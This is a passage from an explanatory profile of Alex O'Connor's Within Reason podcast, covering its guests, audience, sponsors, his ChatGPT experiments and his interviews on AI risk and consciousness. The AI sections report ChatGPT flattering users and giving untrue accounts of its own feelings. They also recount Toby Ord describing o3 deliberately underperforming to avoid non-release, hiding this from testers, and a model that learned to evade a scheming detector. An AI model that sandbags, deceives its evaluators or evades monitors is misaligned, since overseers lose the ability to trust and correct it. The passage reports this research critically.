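Some guests also return in other roles. William Lane Craig defended his argument from the beginning of the universe in June 2020 and came back in March 2023 to discuss the resurrection, so he and O'Connor already knew each other's positions when they debated in 2026. Trent Horn was one of the three guests on the problem of evil. Simon Blackburn, whose answer to Geach helps emotivists explain moral reasoning, came on in July 2025 to discuss emotivism. O'Connor has also shown that he can argue for Christianity against atheists, as he claims. For April Fools' Day in 2022, he announced his conversion and defended it against Stephen Woodford for almost an hour and a half.

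Every guest from episode 2 to episode 25 was a man, as were all but three of the guests in the 2025 run. In 2024, The Freethinker's Samuel McKee listed the show's famous guests and remarked that it needed some women. When New Humanist asked why so many prominent atheists online are men, O'Connor said that YouTube and philosophy are both male-dominated and that women who speak publicly about atheism get far more abuse. Both points may be true, but a host chooses his own guests. In the autumn of 2025, he interviewed two more women, the historian Candida Moss and the philosopher Emily Qureshi-Hurst.

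O'Connor's YouTube channel, which hosts the podcast and his other videos, had 150,000 subscribers when he went to Oxford. It had over 900,000 in September 2024, 1.25 million at the start of March 2025, 1.4 million that May and 1.93 million in April 2026. By November 2026 it had 2.02 million subscribers and 424 million views. The channel gained an average of more than 50,000 subscribers a month between September 2024 and April 2026, but about 13,000 a month after that.

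Subscriber counts measure an audience only roughly, since people rarely unsubscribe from channels they no longer watch. The podcast also has listeners on Apple Podcasts, where it ranked third in the British philosophy chart and thirteenth in the Canadian one on 15 June 2026, according to MyPodcastData's *Within Reason*.

### Sponsors and subscriptions

O'Connor earns money from the podcast partly by reading out advertisements. Huel, which sells plant-based meal replacements, sponsored three of the five episodes he released between 4 May and 18 June 2026. Ground News, which compares how different outlets cover the same story, sponsored the other two. Both companies give a discount to listeners who use O'Connor's link or code.

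O'Connor told Cherwell that he is "pretty selective" about which companies he promotes and how. He tries to read the advertisements with some irony. He worries that when a podcaster praises a product with obviously false sincerity, listeners notice the same tone in the interview and stop believing that too. This is a sensible reason to avoid gushing, though sponsors presumably keep paying because the ironic advertisements still work. He also earns commission on some of the books he recommends but says he doesn't push the links, and joked that this was stupid of him.

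Listeners can now pay O'Connor for early, ad-free episodes through Substack, a subscription platform. In April 2023 he was already offering supporters early access through the podcast's website. He also accepts donations through PayPal. Early in 2026 he advertised tickets to a UK tour, with dates in Cambridge and Newcastle, in the notes to an episode with Sam Harris listed in Moon FM's *Within Reason*.

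### On other people's programmes

Other broadcasters now book O'Connor as both an interviewer and a guest. In October 2024 he moderated a conversation between Dawkins and the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson on Peterson's channel. He also hosted an evening in a packed Los Angeles theatre on Dawkins's last American tour. He told New Humanist that some of Dawkins's ideas about theology are "quite outdated and shallow", though this evidently did not stop them from appearing together. The philosophy festival HowTheLightGetsIn quotes Dawkins calling him "unusually penetrating" on its page about him, *I am unable ... to adopt a belief*. O'Connor says he admires how closely Peterson listens, joking that a bomb could go off and Peterson would still be staring at the speaker and nodding along.

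O'Connor lists Piers Morgan Uncensored, BBC Sunday Morning Live and Channel 4 News among his television appearances. In 2025 and 2026 he also appeared on programmes closer to his own. Closer To Truth has a contributor page for him, and he has appeared on the education site Big Think and on Waking Up, Sam Harris's meditation app. He told the story of his failed A-levels on Jay Shetty's podcast, which introduced him to listeners seeking advice on how to live.

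The longest of these conversations may be the 213-minute one he recorded for the British Bach and Arthur Podcast, released on 29 January 2026. It is longer than any of his own episodes from the previous year. TheTVDB's *Alex O'Connor on New Atheism's Failures, Consequentialism's Flaws* (2026) gives the rest of the title as "and Why Everything is Conscious". Five months later, he asked Frankish whether anything is conscious.

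## Chatbot experiments and interviews about AI

AI became a regular subject for O'Connor in August 2024, when he released voice conversations with ChatGPT about whether it was conscious and whether God exists. He questioned it much as he questions a podcast guest. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which has learned from trillions of words of text to predict what comes next and produces its answers one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it further on people's ratings of its replies so that it talks like a helpful assistant.

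### Calling ChatGPT a liar

The conversation about consciousness, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Exploring AI Consciousness and Communication Truth*, starts with small talk. O'Connor said it was "pretty exciting" that ChatGPT could now speak, and asked how that felt. ChatGPT answered that it was "pretty exciting". From this and a few definitions that ChatGPT gave him, O'Connor built an argument:

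1. ChatGPT said that it was excited.
2. Excitement is a feeling that only a conscious being can have.
3. So if ChatGPT was telling the truth, it is conscious.
4. If it wasn't telling the truth, it lied, although it says it never intentionally lies.

ChatGPT tried to avoid both conclusions by saying that it had no feelings and had used the word to make the conversation more engaging. O'Connor asked how people would react to a politician who gave that excuse. When he moved on to apologies, ChatGPT agreed that a genuine apology usually involves real regret and said that it had felt none, but it apologised again soon afterwards.

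O'Connor then restricted ChatGPT to yes-or-no answers. It agreed that it had said something it knew to be false, that people who do this are lying, and that it was therefore a liar. He asked whether it could also be lying when it denied being conscious. It answered no at first, but changed its answer when he went through the steps again.

O'Connor's argument depends on a change in the definition of lying. ChatGPT had earlier defined a lie as a false statement made with the intention to deceive. In the yes-or-no questions, O'Connor left out the intention and asked only about saying something one knows to be false, which actors do without lying. Even this looser definition applies only if ChatGPT knew something about its own feelings when it spoke. More likely, it repeated O'Connor's phrase because people usually answer a friendly remark that way.

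If ChatGPT sometimes says false things, its denial that it is conscious is poor evidence, but that is no reason to think it is conscious. If it said it was conscious, that would be poor evidence too. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) points out that programmers have given the model the role of an assistant and could have asked it to play a squirrel.

O'Connor said he found it suspicious that ChatGPT gave straight answers about almost everything else but confused ones about consciousness. The confusion probably came from an ordinary conflict between two habits it learned in training: expressing warmth, which people do by talking about their feelings, and denying that it has any feelings.

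### The dinner and the drowning child

In late 2024, O'Connor released "Gaslighting ChatGPT With Ethical Dilemmas". He told ChatGPT that he was about to spend $200 on an anniversary dinner, but had found a calculator showing that the same money could protect 28 children from malaria for a season. He asked whether he had an obligation to donate it. According to the transcript in GoTranscript's *Exploring Moral Dilemmas and Ethical Thought Experiments*, ChatGPT answered that this depended on his values. O'Connor then said that he had come across a child drowning in a pond, and that saving the child would ruin his $200 shoes. This time, ChatGPT answered that he should definitely go in.

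The pond comes from Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* had turned O'Connor towards veganism. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), written while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he should wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer explained this with the principle that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. The principle applies even when the child is far away or many other people could help. Singer concluded that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on luxuries that could prevent deaths abroad, and that giving is a duty, not an act of generosity.

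ChatGPT argued that buying dinner instead of donating is different from leaving someone to drown in a pond, because a donation helps less directly and many other people could give. O'Connor responded by changing the drowning case one detail at a time until it had the features that were supposed to excuse the diner.

| What O'Connor added | The excuse it removes |
|---|---|
| Twenty other people are at the pond, but none of them will help | Somebody else could do it |
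| The children are in another city, and pressing a button lifts one out of the water | The victim is far away and the help is indirect |
| There are 25 children and only 20 buttons | One person cannot solve the whole problem |
| The rescue costs $10 instead of a press of a button | Giving money is different from acting |
| Nobody knows which child the $10 will save | There is no particular person to rescue |
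| The children have malaria, and the $10 buys a mosquito net | Charity is different from an emergency |

ChatGPT told O'Connor to help in every case, though he sometimes had to press it to say "you have an obligation" instead of "it could be argued". It then agreed that he had to give $10 to a malaria charity. O'Connor asked why $200 should be different, and ChatGPT conceded that he had an obligation to give up the dinner. When he said that his wife was crying on the phone, it advised him to balance morality with personal relationships. At the end he admitted that he had made everything up. He had spent much of his summer conversation with ChatGPT calling it a liar.

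The calculator's figure of about $7 a child is reasonable as the cost of protecting a child, since the Malaria Consortium spends roughly that much to give a young child preventive medicine through the rainy season. But O'Connor soon went from "protect" to "save", and most of those 28 children would have survived the season without the medicine. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that saving a life through this programme costs several thousand dollars. If it costs $4,500, then $200 buys a little less than a one-in-twenty chance of saving one child. The $10 net involves the same slip, because the button saves a child for certain and a net only lowers the risk.

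Singer's argument still holds after this correction, because most people would ruin a pair of shoes for a child who had a one-in-twenty chance of drowning. But a donor who wants to be about as sure of saving a life as the man at the pond has to give the price of a good holiday rather than the price of a dinner.

ChatGPT could also have given a better reply, which is that someone who accepts the argument once has no obvious place to stop. People rarely come across drowning children, but another child will be at risk of malaria tomorrow, and the next day. O'Connor's story includes this difficulty, because after rescuing the child he goes to replace his shoes and finds that this $200 could go to charity too. Singer was willing to follow the argument a very long way, but many philosophers think there must be some limit to what morality can demand. ChatGPT mentioned "personal financial considerations"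 but never turned them into an argument.

### How much the conversations prove

ChatGPT's concessions are weak evidence about Singer's argument, because ChatGPT conceded so much else. In the August transcript, O'Connor asks about an apology ChatGPT hasn't made, and ChatGPT explains what it meant by the apology anyway, though the transcript may have missed a line. A fairer test would be to start a new conversation and push ChatGPT toward the opposite conclusion. If O'Connor could also have led it to say that the dinner was fine, its agreement would mainly show that it tends to agree.

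Researchers have found similar instability with more careful methods. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. This bias is relevant to conversations in which O'Connor repeatedly demands a yes or a no. The people they tested did not have it. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot too agreeable.

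O'Connor's conversations are also performances. In the ethics video, ChatGPT recommends a privacy service as "today's sponsor" before he has mentioned one, so he had almost certainly given it instructions that viewers did not hear. Viewers cannot tell from the video how much those instructions affected the rest of the conversation.

The videos work well as philosophy lessons because O'Connor tests each reason separately, as he did with the dog and the pig. They are less useful as a guide to current chatbots, since OpenAI has replaced the models he talked to. In October 2025 he returned to ChatGPT with a video about its guidelines.

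### Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord on catastrophe

O'Connor also interviewed people who worry about much more powerful systems. In *How To Prevent AI Catastrophe*, released on 1 September 2024, he spoke to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom said people have to make AI do what they intend, govern how it is used, and prepare for systems that surpass human abilities. He also thought AI could do a lot to reduce disease and poverty. If machines eventually did all the work, people would have to find another purpose in life, and if the machines could feel, people would have to consider how to treat them.

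In 2025 O'Connor spoke to William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill mainly argued that the world is not ready for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything better than people can. Making such a system obedient would not be enough, because it might obey a dictator. O'Connor's written introduction to the episode, *We're Not Ready for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a ruler who doesn't need to threaten anyone because an AI can persuade each citizen, and swarms of mosquito-sized drones carrying biological weapons. These are mostly MacAskill's warnings, and O'Connor ends the list with "So warns William MacAskill".

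O'Connor pressed MacAskill on what anyone could do about it, and wasn't satisfied with the answer. He later summed it up as "Yeah, I dunno, man," followed by something about getting the government to track microchips. This is funny but a little unfair, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. A government that knows where the chips are has some idea of who could build a dangerous system.

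O'Connor discussed the risks of AI with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, in a conversation released on 27 November 2025. Metacast's machine-made transcript, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), does not label the speakers, but O'Connor is evidently the one asking the questions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord had called AI the most speculative of the major risks to humanity. By 2025 he thought it less speculative and the greatest risk of the decade, though he still allowed that it might not end in catastrophe.

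Ord distinguished four dangers: an AI could seize power for itself, a person could use AI to seize power, terrorists could use it to make biological weapons, or AI systems could gradually earn most of the money until people were at their mercy. He didn't know which was the most dangerous, and warned that some measures against one would make another worse.

Deception alarmed O'Connor most. Ord described tests that Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, ran on a model called o3 with OpenAI's help. In some cases, the testers told the model that it would not be released if it did too well on a certain task. The model deliberately did badly, and wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to hide this from the testers. O'Connor said this sounded "terrifying" to him.

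His next objection, probably his best in the episode, was that later models may seem less spiteful or deceptive only because developers have taught them to hide it better. Ord largely agreed, and described an experiment in which OpenAI used a detector for signs of scheming to try to train a model to stop. By the end, the model was still scheming, but the detector no longer caught it.

In August 2024, O'Connor had asked ChatGPT how to catch a chatbot that was secretly conscious and afraid that people would turn it off. The models Ord described were instead hiding what they could do and how they were getting their results, which would not require them to feel anything.

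O'Connor made the same point by comparing an AI's goal to a fire's. Someone might say that a fire "wants" to spread to the next piece of wood without supposing that it has desires. Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, likewise warns in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay* that people often wrongly assume AI would have to become conscious before it could threaten humanity.

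The comparison with fire is right about consciousness but makes AI sound too simple. A chess program responds to its opponent, whereas a fire doesn't change what it does because a firefighter is watching. Ord explained that the program can learn to disguise an attack because obvious attacks fail. He added that a system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid damage and to gain money and influence, since these would help it achieve that goal.

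O'Connor drew a more hopeful conclusion from the fire. If an AI can't change its most basic goal, he suggested, perhaps the only worry is that it will pursue the goal people gave it in the wrong way. Ord also doubted that an AI could change that goal, but said that people may fail to give it the one they intended. Training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different goals. He told an old story, probably invented, about a program trained to spot tanks in photographs that learned to spot cloudy weather instead, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Even a correctly learned goal can be too simple. A company that tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't want the galaxy turned into paperclips.

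O'Connor asked Ord what policy he would introduce first if he were dictator for an hour. Ord said he would make the leading American AI companies explain what their new models were doing and submit to inspections. He also wanted a deal with China to keep either country from rushing to build superintelligence. O'Connor doubted that politicians would take the danger as seriously as they had taken nuclear weapons, and imagined Donald Trump calling AI "that fancy computer thing".

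### Could a machine be conscious?

O'Connor gave his views on machine consciousness most directly in the Francis Crick Institute's *What is consciousness?* (2025), a panel discussion with three scientists that the physicist Brian Cox chaired in London. They all accepted roughly the same definition, that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. O'Connor thinks that, on this definition, brain scans cannot capture consciousness. He argued that scientists could know everything about the brain of someone who hears voices and still not know what hearing them is like.

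The neuroscientist Steve Fleming replied that this sets an unfairly high standard. Scientists might explain why seeing differs from hearing without being able to tell anyone what it is like to be a bat. Fleming regards consciousness as something a system does, just as a computer that plays chess is really playing chess, and he expects that AI will eventually be conscious.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, disagreed. A computer can simulate a storm in detail without producing rain, and he thinks a simulated brain might likewise produce no experience. Both comparisons are sound, so the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like chess or rain. Fleming can't settle it by building a machine that does everything a conscious person does, because Seth could still call it a simulation.

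O'Connor sided with neither. He joked that AI might one day explain consciousness, as it had helped with protein folding, and that people could then use the explanation to test the AI, unless it deceived them. Then he asked how many ChatGPTs there would be if ChatGPT were conscious. It commiserates with one user about a bad day while congratulating another on a good one. Either a single mind would feel good and bad at once, or each conversation would have its own mind, although the same system produces them all.

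This doesn't show that a chatbot couldn't be conscious, since counting minds is hard in people too. Earlier in the discussion, O'Connor had described patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one experiment, the right half received an instruction to walk to the door. When the experimenter asked why the patient had got up, the left half, which handles most speech, made up a reason, such as wanting some air. O'Connor stressed that these patients believe what they say, so they are not lying.

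The example of split-brain patients would have been useful in O'Connor's ChatGPT video. The video offers a choice between "conscious" and "liar", which leaves out a speaker that gives a false account of itself without lying, because it doesn't know the truth. O'Connor's interview with Sam Harris, *What Is Experience?* (2026), returned to split-brain patients and also covered AI and deception.

The question of how many minds there are is also difficult for panpsychism, the view that some very simple form of consciousness exists at the most basic level of reality. O'Connor defended this view on the panel as interesting and worth pursuing. A panpsychist can say that the matter in a computer has some trace of consciousness, but would say the same of a table. Whether ChatGPT has a mind of its own depends on how small conscious things combine into one larger mind, which O'Connor admitted is a great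 mystery.

Seth returned to Within Reason in April 2026. His main argument, as O'Connor summarises it in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Some neurons interact with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive, so a complete copy of the brain would have to reproduce metabolism too, which silicon may be unable to do. This leaves open whether consciousness itself depends on metabolism, since the brain might need it only for fuel and repairs. The episode title overstates Seth's view. Kossowska (2026), in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, reports him as arguing that conscious AI is "very unlikely". Judging by the chapter titles, O'Connor again questioned whether what the brain is can be separated from what it does, and whether scientists study consciousness at all.

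A few weeks later Richard Dawkins, O'Connor's boyhood hero and occasional stage partner, suggested in an article that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, because he found its abilities hard to explain otherwise. Seth (2026), in *Dawkins*, replied that the chatbot was "just all talk". Dawkins had written that he kept his doubts about Claude's consciousness from "her" for fear of hurting her feelings, whereas O'Connor had not held back with ChatGPT.
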